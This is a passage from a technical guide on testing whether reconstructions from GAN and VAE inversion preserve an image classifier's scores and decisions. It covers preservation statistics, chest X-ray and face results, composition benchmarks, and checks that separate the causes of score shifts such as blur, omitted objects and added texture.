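4. Run the classifier on the original and on the reconstruction, with the same resizing and normalization.
5. Store both scores for every image. Averages alone do not show how many decisions changed.

Testing on held-out images matters because autoencoders usually reconstruct their training images better than new ones. Classifiers also tend to score their training images far from the decision threshold, where a small shift in score does not change the class. If the inversion needs an aligned crop, the classifier should score the same crop of the original, or the shift will include the effect of cropping.

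### What to report

| Statistic | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision preservation | Share of images with the same predicted class before and after reconstruction | Changes in score that stay on one side of the threshold |
| Mean signed shift | Average of f(x̂) − f(x) | Shifts in opposite directions, which cancel |
| Spread of logit shifts | Standard deviation of logit f(x̂) − logit f(x) | The direction of the shift, and how close the scores were to the threshold |
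| Accuracy on reconstructions | Share of reconstructions whose predicted class matches the true label | New errors offset by corrected ones |
| AUC on reconstructions | Probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one | Any shift that leaves the ranking intact |

Decision preservation answers the question most directly, but it needs a confidence interval. For a share p among n images, the Wilson interval is

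$$\frac{p + \frac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{k^2}{n}}$$

with k = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 460 of 500 images keep their class, preservation is 92% and the interval runs from 89% to 94%. With 46 of 50 it runs from 81% to 97%. Even if all of 20 images keep their class, the lower limit is only 84%.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores. If reconstruction halved every logit and then subtracted 1, the AUC would stay the same, but every image with an original probability between 0.50 and 0.88 would change from positive to negative. Accuracy can also hide changed decisions. If reconstruction turns 5% of a classifier's decisions from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy does not change, but decision preservation is 90%.

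Each statistic should also be reported separately for each class. If a classifier labels 5% of the original images positive but labels every reconstruction negative, decision preservation is 95% overall and zero among the images first labeled positive. Decision preservation is naturally split by the class predicted for the original. Splitting the mean shift and its spread by true label is also informative.

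The classifier also needs to be tested on unedited reconstructions within each subgroup, because some kinds of image reconstruct worse than others. In *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found that the faces StyleGAN2 reconstructed worst contained text, large head accessories or objects other than faces. If one group of people wears head coverings more often, the classifier's scores for that group may shift more, which can also bias comparisons of edit effects between groups.

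### How a mean near zero can hide changed decisions

A simple model shows how many decisions can change while the mean shift stays at zero. Suppose the original logits follow a normal distribution centred on the threshold, with standard deviation τ. Reconstruction adds an independent, normally distributed shift with mean zero and standard deviation s. The share of images that change class is then

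$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{\tau}$$

A plot of each image's shift against its original logit, each divided by its standard deviation (s for the shifts, τ for the logits), shows why. The points form a circular cloud. The images that change class lie in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(s/τ), so they make up a fraction arctan(s/τ)/π of all images. With τ = 2, 3% of decisions change when s = 0.2, 8% when s = 0.5 and 15% when s = 1. The mean shift is zero in all three cases, in both logits and probability.

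Class changes occur mostly in images near the threshold. With s = 1, an image with an original probability of 0.60 has a 34% chance of changing class, compared with 0.2% for an image at 0.95. A test set of clear-cut cases will therefore overstate decision preservation for borderline images. The test images should resemble those the study will explain.

### Three chest X-ray classifiers

Cohen and colleagues ran the no-edit test on the plain autoencoder behind Gifsplanation. They used three existing classifiers. XRV-all learned from seven X-ray datasets and XRV-mimic_ch from only one of those seven. JF Healthcare's classifier was an entry in a public competition. The table gives the mean probability on originals and on reconstructions, for images with and without each condition, with 500 images behind each pair of means. Cohen and colleagues subtract the reconstruction's score from the original's.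 Here the sign is reversed, so that a negative number means that reconstruction lowered the score. (Because of rounding, some shifts differ by 0.01 from the difference between the printed means.)

| Classifier | Condition | Positives, x → x̂ | Shift | Negatives, x → x̂ | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRV-all | Atelectasis | 0.45 → 0.32 | −0.13 | 0.33 → 0.22 | −0.11 |
| | Cardiomegaly | 0.53 → 0.40 | −0.13 | 0.19 → 0.13 | −0.07 |
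| | Effusion | 0.55 → 0.45 | −0.09 | 0.22 → 0.19 | −0.03 |
| | Lung opacity | 0.64 → 0.53 | −0.11 | 0.29 → 0.28 | −0.01 |
| | Mass | 0.61 → 0.49 | −0.12 | 0.41 → 0.37 | −0.05 |
| | Pneumothorax | 0.49 → 0.43 | −0.06 | 0.34 → 0.28 | −0.06 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Atelectasis | 0.55 → 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.45 → 0.37 | −0.08 |
| | Cardiomegaly | 0.60 → 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.42 → 0.40 | −0.02 |
| | Effusion | 0.60 → 0.48 | −0.12 | 0.33 → 0.26 | −0.07 |
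| | Lung opacity | 0.59 → 0.39 | −0.20 | 0.38 → 0.24 | −0.14 |
| | Pneumothorax | 0.54 → 0.45 | −0.09 | 0.46 → 0.40 | −0.06 |
| JF Healthcare | Atelectasis | 0.47 → 0.36 | −0.11 | 0.30 → 0.34 | +0.04 |
| | Cardiomegaly | 0.70 → 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.29 → 0.36 | +0.08 |
| | Effusion | 0.54 → 0.32 | −0.22 | 0.18 → 0.22 | +0.04 |

On average, reconstruction lowered the probability by 0.12 for positives and by 0.04 for negatives. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder removes some of the features that cause a high prediction. That fits the two XRV classifiers, whose means fell in every row, but it does not by itself explain why the JF Healthcare classifier's scores fell for positives and rose for negatives.

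These shifts are large for classifiers that Cohen and colleagues calibrated to an operating point of 0.5. The mean score of the positives was above 0.5 in 11 of the 14 rows for the originals, but in only two for the reconstructions, with a third at 0.50. The table contains no spreads and no counts of changed decisions, so the share of decisions that stayed the same is unknown. That share is unlikely to have been high for the positives, given such large mean shifts so close to the threshold.

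The effusion scores of the JF Healthcare classifier also show why the mean shift needs to be reported separately for each class. In a test set where 15% of the X-rays showed an effusion, a shift of −0.22 in the positives and +0.04 in the negatives would average to almost zero. A reader who saw only the overall mean would conclude that reconstruction had no effect on the score.

### What compression does near a threshold

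The gap between the mean scores of positives and negatives narrowed in 13 of the 14 rows and stayed the same in the other. The average gap across all rows shrank from 0.23 to 0.15, and the gap in the JF Healthcare classifier's effusion scores shrank from 0.36 to 0.10.

The effect of such compression depends on where the scores converge. The straight line through the two pairs of effusion means is

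$$f(\hat{x}) \approx 0.17 + 0.28\, f(x)$$

On this line, a score of about 0.24 stays the same after reconstruction, while higher scores fall towards it and lower ones rise. Even an original with a probability of 1 would get only 0.45, below the 0.5 threshold, so every positive decision would become negative and every negative one would stay negative. Individual images surely do not all follow a line drawn through two averages, and some reconstructions probably did score above 0.5. But the line shows that when scores converge well below the threshold, decisions change mostly from positive to negative.

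If the scores had converged on 0.5 itself, compression alone would not have changed any decision, but every score would have moved closer to the threshold. Smaller edits would then have been enough to cross it, making the classifier appear more sensitive to the edited feature than it is on real images, even with decision preservation at 100%. The report should therefore include the size of the shifts as well as the number of changed decisions.

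The compression also matters for the reader study in the same paper. Two radiologists used Gifsplanation's animations to judge 240 X-rays that the XRV-all classifier had scored above 0.5. The animations consist of decoded images, so if an X-ray had scored only slightly above 0.5, even its unedited frame could well have scored below 0.5. A radiologist may then have watched an animation that was meant to explain a positive prediction but had no frame near the start that the classifier would score as positive.

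### Accuracy on reconstructed faces, cars and small photographs

Chai and colleagues wanted to improve a classifier's accuracy by averaging its scores over several generated variants of a photograph. To make the variants they first had to invert the photograph, so they also measured accuracy on unedited reconstructions. They started from an encoder's prediction and refined it with up to 500 optimization steps. For a classifier that detects smiles, with an accuracy of 93.6% on the original test photographs, the results were:

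| Optimization steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS distance | 0.443 | 0.252 | 0.219 | 0.179 | 0.152 |
| Accuracy on reconstructions | 92.2% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Most of the lost accuracy came back within 50 steps, and the rest by 250. The reconstructions kept improving after that, but accuracy did not. The final difference of 0.2 points amounts to about six of the 2,824 test faces.

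These accuracies give only a range for the share of decisions that reconstruction preserved. In a two-class problem, a decision changes only when the classifier is right about either the original or its reconstruction, but not both. After 500 steps, the classifier's error rate was 6.4% on originals and 6.6% on reconstructions. Between 0.2% and 13% of decisions therefore changed, depending on how many faces the classifier got wrong in both versions. This means that between 87% and 99.8% of decisions were preserved. The stored scores would give the exact figure, but a study that publishes only the two accuracies allows readers to calculate only a range like this.

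Detecting smiles is an easy test because the photographs were aligned faces, the subject that GANs reproduce best, and because the smile classifier first averages each block of 4 × 4 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail that inversion loses. Results were far worse on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes such as ships and dogs. A classifier that was 95.04% accurate on the originals was 84.68% accurate on the reconstructions. By the same reasoning, between about 10% and 20% of its decisions changed. This happened even though Chai and colleagues had made the inversion easier by first predicting the class of each image and starting from the average code for that class.

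The car dataset has 196 classes defined by make, model and year, but the generator could not recover such details, so Chai and colleagues merged a subset of the cars into three types: SUV, sedan and cab. That was reasonable for their purpose, but someone who has to explain a classifier for makes of car cannot merge the classes this way. The smile result is also weak evidence of how such a classifier would respond.

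In one of their experiments, reconstruction raised the classifier's accuracy by changing its decisions. They altered face photographs with adversarial attacks, which sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy, and then inverted the altered images. Accuracy was much higher on the reconstructions than on the attacked images because the generator did not reproduce much of the adversarial pattern. This helps defend against attacks, but it is a failure when the goal is to explain a mistake, because the counterfactual would start from an image on which the classifier no longer makes that mistake.

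In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) explained classifiers for eye photographs and chest X-rays only if performance on held-out images was above roughly 0.8. This was a sensible requirement, meant to ensure that there was a real signal to visualize, and the same threshold would be worth applying to the reconstructions. Their generator also receives the classifier's output for the original image as an input, which can help the reconstruction get a similar score. With this kind of design, high decision preservation is weaker evidence that the original visual evidence survived, because the generator could in principle produce the score by drawing typical signs of the disease.

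### The composition axiom

Research on causal models of images has a no-edit test of its own. These models generate an image from its "parents", the attributes that directly cause its appearance, such as the identity and colour of a digit. A counterfactual function F takes an image, its present parents and a new set of parents, and returns the altered image. According to the axiom of composition, setting the parents to the values they already have must not change anything:

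$$F(x, pa, pa) = x$$

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turned the axiom into a measurement. They apply this null intervention m times, each time to the previous output, and measure the distance from the original:

$$\mathrm{composition}^{(m)}(x) = d\big(x,\, F^{(m)}(x, pa, pa)\big)$$

For a single pass (m = 1), composition is ordinary reconstruction error, and *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines it that way, as an absolute pixel error. Larger values of m expose drift, because an error too small to notice after one pass becomes visible if each pass repeats it in the same direction.

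Monteiro and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits in random colours. A VAE had an error of 5.98 after one cycle and 17.36 after ten. Without its encoder, the same VAE drew an arbitrary digit of the right class and colour, and the error was 19.04. After ten cycles, the full VAE's output was therefore only slightly closer to the original than an arbitrary digit of the same class and colour. A GAN trained with a penalty on null interventions had an error of 4.92 after one cycle, compared with the VAE's 5.98.

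A second experiment used computer-drawn scenes that six known attributes determine completely. The VAE's error was 1.62 after both one cycle and ten, while the GAN's rose from 5.11 to 5.16. Because the attributes describe the whole image, there is no other information for the code to lose between cycles. Nearly all of the GAN's error arose in the first pass, so a stable error over later cycles does not mean that the first reconstruction was accurate.

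Biased training data made composition worse. When colour and digit were strongly correlated in training, the VAE's error after one cycle rose from 5.98 to 9.20 on test images without the correlation. In one such model, repeated cycles quickly changed the digit's colour. This makes it harder to test whether a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, because a generator trained on the same data may alter the unusual images, such as a digit in the wrong colour, that would reveal it.

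### What the benchmarks found for GANs and VAEs

Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, compared a VAE, a GAN and a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of latent variables instead of a single code. The table gives LPIPS distances from the original after one and after ten null interventions. (For the celebrity faces, it uses the simpler of two causal models.)

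| Images | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.026 → 0.075 | 0.006 → 0.024 | 0.049 → 0.184 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.295 → 0.424 | 0.063 → 0.200 | 0.290 → 0.462 |
| Brain MRI | 0.306 → 0.384 | 0.101 → 0.156 | 0.268 → 0.323 |

The hierarchical VAE was clearly the most faithful. The VAE and the GAN had similar distances on faces and brains but made different errors. The VAE blurred the brain scans but kept their structure. The GAN returned sharp scans with distorted grey and white matter, and on faces it changed the features and the background. The GAN's errors are more dangerous for a person reading a counterfactual, because a sharp image can hide the fact that its anatomy has changed. Pixel distance was a poor measure of image quality on faces. The VAE's distance fell from 127.8 to 123.4 over the ten cycles, while its images became visibly worse.

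Part of the VAEs' advantage may come from pixels that bypass the code. In the benchmark's formulation, the VAE and the hierarchical VAE predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel and build the counterfactual from the original image:

$$x' = \mu' + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,(x - \mu)$$

where the primes mark the values under the new parents. The GAN has to pass everything through its latent code. With no intervention and an unchanged code, μ′ = μ and σ′ = σ, and the formula returns x exactly. The distances in the table are above zero, so the reconstructions cannot have followed the formula with identical means and deviations. Before comparing composition scores, a reader should check whether the method copies pixels from the original, because a model that does so can score well with a code that holds very little.

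A newer benchmark, *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025), found similar results. A hierarchical VAE kept high image fidelity through ten passes on whole brain volumes, while the GAN-based models had the worst composition after one pass and deteriorated further. One of them, HA-GAN, enlarged the brain's fluid-filled ventricles over repeated passes. Enlarged ventricles are a common sign of Alzheimer's disease, so this kind of drift could raise a dementia classifier's score without any edit.

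These benchmarks measure distances between images. To apply the cycle test to a classifier, one can replace the distance with the change in score, f(F^(m)(x, pa, pa)) − f(x), and plot it against m. The image and the score may drift by different amounts. The VAE without an encoder lost all the handwriting of the original digit, yet an independent classifier still recognized the intended digit in 97% of its images. A counterfactual usually involves only one inversion, so the value at m = 1 is the one that affects the explanation. Later cycles help show the direction in which the model pushes an image.

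*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests stricter versions of the test, such as changing several attributes one at a time and comparing the result with that of changing them all at once. Applied to a counterfactual explanation, this comparison would show whether a classifier's score depends on the order of the edits.

A model can have a good composition score without being able to make counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns its input has a perfect score but is useless. Monteiro and colleagues measured the trade-off between low composition error and successful edits on faces, using a hierarchical VAE with 42 latent variables. When they inferred all 42 from the photograph, the composition error was 3.7, but edits to the smile succeeded less often, with an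 F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.85. When they inferred only eight, the F1 score rose to 0.93 and the composition error to 20.9. Decision preservation has the same weakness, so it should be reported with a measure of whether the edits work.

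## Finding out why the classifier's output moved

A reconstruction shift can have at least four causes, which tend to move the score for a class in different ways:

| Cause | Effect on the image | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail averaged away | Thin lines, pores and grain fade | Falls if the detail is evidence for the class, rises if it is evidence against it |
| Objects left out | A person or a fence disappears | Falls if the class depends on the object, rises if it depends on the object's absence |
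| Pull toward common classes | An unusual image comes back looking typical | Falls for rare classes, rises for common ones |
| Texture added by the generator | A faint pattern covers the whole image | Either direction, but often similar from image to image |

Several causes can act on the same image. In the X-ray test, the JF Healthcare classifier's scores fell for positives and rose for negatives, which lost evidence alone could not explain. Reconstructions that were closer to the typical X-ray would produce both changes, but Cohen and colleagues did not test for this.

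### Why squared error produces blur

A decoder has to return one image for each code, even when many different photographs share that code. Write m = E[x|z] for the average of those photographs, and suppose the decoder returns some image g. Since x − g = (x − m) + (m − g), and x − m averages to zero, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-g\|^2 \mid z\big] = \|g-m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\|x-m\|^2 \mid z\big]$$

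The decoder can change only the first term, which is zero when g = m. The best decoder therefore returns the average photograph, and the variation among the photographs remains as error. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2017) proves this for a VAE with any given encoder, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same derivation.

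Suppose the code doesn't specify which of ten positions a one-pixel-wide line occupies. The average of the ten possible images contains ten lines, each with a tenth of the true contrast, and its squared error is 0.9. Leaving the line out gives an error of 1.0. Drawing one sharp line at a random position gives an average error of 1.8, although that image would look the most realistic. A fracture detector that depends on a thin dark line would probably give the averaged image a lower score.

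GAN training does not use this loss, but GAN inversion usually includes a pixel term, so the search faces similar penalties. If the generator cannot put a strand of hair exactly where it belongs, a smooth patch has a lower pixel error than a strand in the wrong place.

The Fourier transform F shows which details disappear. It splits an image into waves, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high frequencies for fine detail. If S(ω) is the average power at frequency ω, a decoder that returns the conditional mean satisfies

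$$S_x(\omega) = S_{\hat{x}}(\omega) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(F[x](\omega) \mid z)\big]$$

The reconstructions therefore lose the most power at the frequencies that the code determines least. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu argue that these are the high frequencies, because a small code has no room for sensor noise and similar detail (*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, 2026). They describe this as an assumption with empirical support, not a guarantee. In the VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion, reconstruction error correlated at 0.94 with an image's high-frequency content. The loss function also contributes, because low frequencies hold most of the power in natural images and so dominate the squared error (*Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders*, 2023).

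Perceptual and adversarial loss terms reduce blur but do not eliminate reconstruction error. According to Nebioglu and colleagues, the network features used in perceptual losses are insensitive to sensor noise, and Stable Diffusion's VAE shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight.

### A linear example with two features

Suppose an image consists of two uncorrelated features with mean zero, x₁ with variance 9 and x₂ with variance 0.04. A linear autoencoder with one latent unit can keep only one direction. The best such autoencoder under squared error performs principal component analysis, which keeps the direction of greatest variance (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024, *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*). Reconstruction therefore preserves x₁ and sets x₂ to 0, losing 0.04 of a total variance of 9.04, or about 0.4%.

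Now let the classifier's logit be

$$f(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 5\,x_2 - 0.3$$

For the image (2, 0.3), the logit is 0.2 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.4, which gives a probability of 0.80. The autoencoder retains 99.6% of the variance, but it reconstructs the image as (2, 0), which has a logit of −0.1 and a probability of 0.475, so the predicted class changes.

The feature x₂ accounts for 92% of the variance in the logit. If both features follow normal distributions, reconstruction changes about 37% of all decisions.

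Balestriero and LeCun found a similar mismatch in real images. A network trained on small photographs reduced to the directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance reached 45% accuracy. Another network, trained on the lowest-variance directions, which explain 20% of the variance, reached 55%. In a separate comparison, autoencoders with the same reconstruction error produced features that gave classification accuracies from 50% to almost 90%.

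The networks in the first experiment were trained on the reduced images, so the experiment shows where useful information lies, not how an existing classifier would respond to the loss. The mismatch was small for images without backgrounds and grew as the number of classes increased and the images became more realistic. This suggests that a classifier with many fine-grained classes needs the most careful testing.

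### Estimating the shift from the gradient

If the residual r is small, a first-order expansion of f(x̂) = f(x − r) gives

$$f(\hat{x}) - f(x) \approx -\nabla f(x)\cdot r = -\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|r\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the residual. Pixel distance determines only ‖r‖. The shift also depends on how steep the classifier is and on whether the residual lies in a direction to which it responds.

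A second classifier, whose logit is 0.7x₁, gives the image (2, 0.3) the same logit as the classifier above, 1.4. Both classifiers receive the same reconstruction, which has a squared pixel error of 0.09. The first classifier's score falls from 0.80 to 0.475, while the second's stays at 0.80 because its gradient is perpendicular to the residual.

When f is a logit and the threshold is zero, the estimate predicts a change of class if ∇f(x)·r has the same sign as f(x) and

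$$|\nabla f(x)\cdot r| > |f(x)|$$

The right-hand side is the margin, the distance of the logit from the threshold. A residual shorter than |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ cannot satisfy this condition, whatever its direction. For the first classifier, this minimum length is 1.4/5.0 = 0.28. The residual has length 0.3 and points almost exactly along the gradient, so it barely satisfies the condition.

A residual with a random direction would hardly move the score of a real image. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.003. A large shift therefore suggests that the residual contains something the classifier uses, although a long residual or a very steep classifier can also cause one.

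The gradient also shows why bounding the image error may do little to limit the error in a classifier's score. *Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries* (2023) proves, under certain assumptions, that if every reconstruction lies within a distance τ of its original, every estimated counterfactual lies within τ of the true one. In the example, τ = 0.31 would satisfy that condition, but the class would still change. The bound on the score error would be τ times the classifier's steepest slope.

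The estimate is exact for a linear logit but not for the corresponding probability. At the original image, the probability falls by 0.159 for each unit of logit lost, so the estimated probability after a logit shift of −1.5 is 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56. The actual probability is 0.475, which is on the other side of the threshold. Calculating with logits avoids this error.

Redundant evidence causes a different one. Suppose a classifier recognizes glasses from either lens. Removing one lens leaves the score almost unchanged, so the gradient at the original is small, but removing both changes the class. Missing objects are therefore a poor case for the estimate. An exact version adds up the gradient along the straight line from the original to the reconstruction:

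$$f(\hat{x}) - f(x) = -\int_0^1 \nabla f(x - t\,r)\cdot r\; dt$$

*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) presents both the gradient estimate and the integral as ways to map the differences between a real image and a counterfactual. The counterfactuals came from a cycle-GAN, a network that translates images from one class to another. A small extension is to apply the integral to an original and its unedited reconstruction, which attributes a share of the reconstruction shift to each pixel. However, the images along the line between the two are cross-fades, and a classifier may respond oddly to them.

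### Objects the generator leaves out

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, studied which objects are missing from the images of three GANs. They ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. They then measured the distance between the two sets by applying the FID formula to the pixel counts for each class instead of to Inception's features. For bedrooms, the distance from real images was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.6. Even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

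These counts describe the generator's output in general. To see what happens to a particular photograph, Bau and colleagues had to invert it, and a poor inversion could lose an object that the generator is able to draw. They separated the two possibilities by inverting only the later layers:

1. Split the generator into early layers and a remaining part, G_f, which turns intermediate features into an image.
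2. Predict a code for the photograph with an encoder, and compute the features that this code produces.
3. Optimize small changes to the early layers' outputs until G_f reproduces the photograph as closely as possible.
4. Compare the result with the photograph.

G_f can make every image that the full generator can make, so the full generator cannot draw anything that G_f cannot. This method recovered the features and pixels of generated images, for which an exact answer exists, almost perfectly. Large differences on real photographs are therefore unlikely to come from the search. They show the generator's limit, in the sense used earlier for inversion.

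In reconstructing church photographs, the generator left out large human figures and the parallel bars of a fence entirely, rather than blurring or distorting them. A viewer who saw only the reconstruction would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing, and a classifier that relies on the presence of people would probably give it a lower score.

Rarity only partly explains these omissions. Bau and colleagues note that the church generator omitted people, although people appear more often in the training photographs than some other objects, such as fountains. Checking that an object is common in the training data therefore does not rule out its omission.

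Their results also show reconstructions being pulled toward a common class. A generator trained on bedrooms turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. This is an extreme case because the photograph was outside the training domain, but averaging can have the same effect within a domain. If 95 of every 100 training images with a given code are healthy and five have a lesion in the same place, a decoder trained with squared error draws the lesion at 5% of its contrast. The next section describes a medical case from work on StylEx, a GAN-based explanation method, where reconstructed retinal images collapsed to "healthy".

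A segmentation network can count only the objects on a fixed list. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids this limit by using networks that learn their own visual concepts from images. It compares how often each concept occurs in natural and generated images, and reports examples of suppressed and exaggerated concepts in four popular generators. Exaggeration matters here because a reconstruction that gains a feature can raise the classifier's score when it should have stayed low.

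### Texture the generator adds

In photographs, power falls steadily as frequency rises. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) found that in images from GANs and VAEs, power levels off at the highest frequencies. Earlier work had attributed this to up-convolution, the operation that enlarges feature maps inside a generator. The 2019 paper found that up-convolution affected the spectrum but not necessarily its rate of decay, and favoured an explanation based on correlations within the convolution filters.

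Later experiments showed that the type of upsampling strongly affects the frequency content of generated images. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) largely removed the discrepancy by replacing the last upsampling step, which had inserted zeros between pixels. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) found that generators that interpolate between pixels have the opposite problem and produce too little high-frequency content. GANs also have trouble with high frequencies themselves. When *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) swapped the low and high frequencies of the training images, the GANs performed significantly worse.

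Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, found that some generators produce too much high-frequency energy and others too little, but that in all the types they tested, power turns upward at the very highest frequencies. The reconstructions of several VAEs also had this upturn, while real photographs did not. A VAE can therefore remove fine detail from an image and also add a faint pattern to it.

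Li and colleagues trace the upturn to the generator's nonlinear activations. A convolution can strengthen or weaken a frequency in its input but cannot create a new one. A nonlinear function can. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency:

$$\cos^2(kt) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2kt)$$

Over many layers, these new frequencies accumulate at the top of the spectrum. The upturn almost vanished when Li and colleagues removed the activations from Stable Diffusion's VAE, and it weakened substantially when they replaced the trained weights with random ones. The derivation leaves out upsampling and normalization, so it isolates one mechanism without ruling out others.

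Some generated images also have sharp peaks in their spectra, typically at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) reports that passing an image through a generator's autoencoder leaves similar artifacts, so even unedited reconstructions can contain them.

A classifier can react strongly to such traces. Nebioglu and colleagues used a classifier that detects generated images. It labelled 1% of real photographs as fake, but 91% after the photographs had passed through Stable Diffusion's VAE with no edit. Reconstruction alone caused this shift, but the classifier was trained to find traces of generation. A classifier for smiles or pneumonia has no such training, so its response could be far weaker.

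In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) examined how much ordinary classifiers depend on high frequencies. They split small photographs into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part and classified each separately. In eight selected examples, the classifier got the low-frequency image wrong, although it looked almost identical to the original, and got the barely recognizable high-frequency image right.

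The examples show what can happen, but they don't show how often it does. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested them on complete photographs. At the cutoff used for the eight examples, the network trained on low frequencies reached 75% accuracy, and the one trained on high frequencies reached 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that classifiers use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. Blur and added texture are therefore plausible causes of a shift, but a researcher should test whether they caused it.

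### Checks that separate the causes

Restoring part of the residual or blurring the original should change the classifier's output in a different pattern for each cause. The predictions in this table follow from the reasoning above, not from an experiment that tested them together.

| Cause | Restoring high frequencies | Restoring low frequencies | Restoring one region | Blurring the original to match |
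|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail averaged away | Recovers most of the score | Little effect | Helps where the detail matters | Reproduces the shift |
| Object left out | Recovers the object's edges only | Recovers most of the score | One region recovers most of it | Does not reproduce the shift |
| Pull toward a common class | Small or moderate effect | Recovers most of the score | Several regions may each help | Does not reproduce the shift |
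| Texture added | Recovers most of the score | Little effect | Recovery grows with the area restored | Does not reproduce the shift |

For the frequency check, take the Fourier transform of the residual, keep the frequencies below a cutoff, and transform back to get r_low. The remainder is r_high. Then score x̂, x̂ + r_low, x̂ + r_high and x. The contribution of the high frequencies, averaged over the two orders of restoration, is

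$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[f(\hat{x}+r_{\text{high}})-f(\hat{x}) + f(x)-f(\hat{x}+r_{\text{low}})\Big]$$

Suppose the four logits are −0.1, 0.1, 1.1 and 1.4. The high frequencies then contribute 1.25 and the low ones 0.25, which add up to the lost 1.5. The result can depend on the cutoff, so it is worth trying several. Wang and colleagues classified the low and high frequencies of whole images separately. Applying this method to a residual is an inference from their work.

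Eckstein and colleagues published a method much like the region check. They rank the pixels by their contribution to the difference between a real image and its counterfactual, copy the highest-ranked real pixels into the counterfactual, and record the classifier's score as the copied area grows. That the method also works with an unedited reconstruction in place of the counterfactual is again an inference. If the reconstruction seems to have left out an object, copying the whole object makes more sense than copying scattered pixels, and copying a random region of the same size serves as a control.

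Copying a region can also create a seam around it. Nebioglu and colleagues varied the seam separately from the autoencoded background and found that the background, not the seam, drove their detector's response, but a fracture classifier might react differently to an artificial edge. Copying the same region from the reconstruction into the original shows whether losing the original detail there is enough to shift the classifier's output.

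The blur check needs a filter that matches the reconstruction. One option is to multiply each frequency of the original by

$$H(\omega) = \min\left(1, \sqrt{S_{\hat{x}}(\omega)/S_x(\omega)}\right)$$

with the power averaged over many images. The limit of 1 prevents the filter from imitating added texture. If the blurred original scores about the same as the reconstruction, loss of detail is enough to explain the shift. This version of the check is also only an inference.

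A negative result is harder to interpret because a GAN can replace real hair with invented hair of equal power. The filter then changes nothing, even though the original detail is gone. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) cites evidence that images altered by simple rules such as blurring can lie far from the training data and bias the classifier.

Another way to test for added texture is to change the decoder. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, found that the trace an autoencoder leaves is specific to its exact decoder. Detection with the right Stable Diffusion decoder caught 94 to 100% of that generator's images, compared with 7 to 42% with nearly identical versions. When two such decoders reconstruct the same photograph, texture is the more likely cause if the classifier's shift differs sharply between them, and lost content is more likely if the shift stays the same. Mild blur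 or resizing weakened the trace, so a classifier that shrinks its input may be less affected by it. Pandey studied how to detect generated images and did not test this use with other classifiers.

The last check compares the classifier with a more robust one, such as a network given adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool it. If only the original classifier's score moves, the likely reason is its sensitivity to faint detail or texture. If both scores move, the reconstruction has probably lost visible content. This interpretation is an inference from mixed results. Adversarial training made the networks of Wang and colleagues less sensitive to the highest frequencies, but more sensitive when the cutoff was low enough to count middle frequencies as high. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) cites a finding that defended networks are nearly as vulnerable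 to low-frequency changes as undefended ones. The two classifiers may also rely on different evidence, so a stable score from the robust one does not prove that the reconstruction kept the evidence the original classifier uses.

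## Making the inversion preserve the classifier's output

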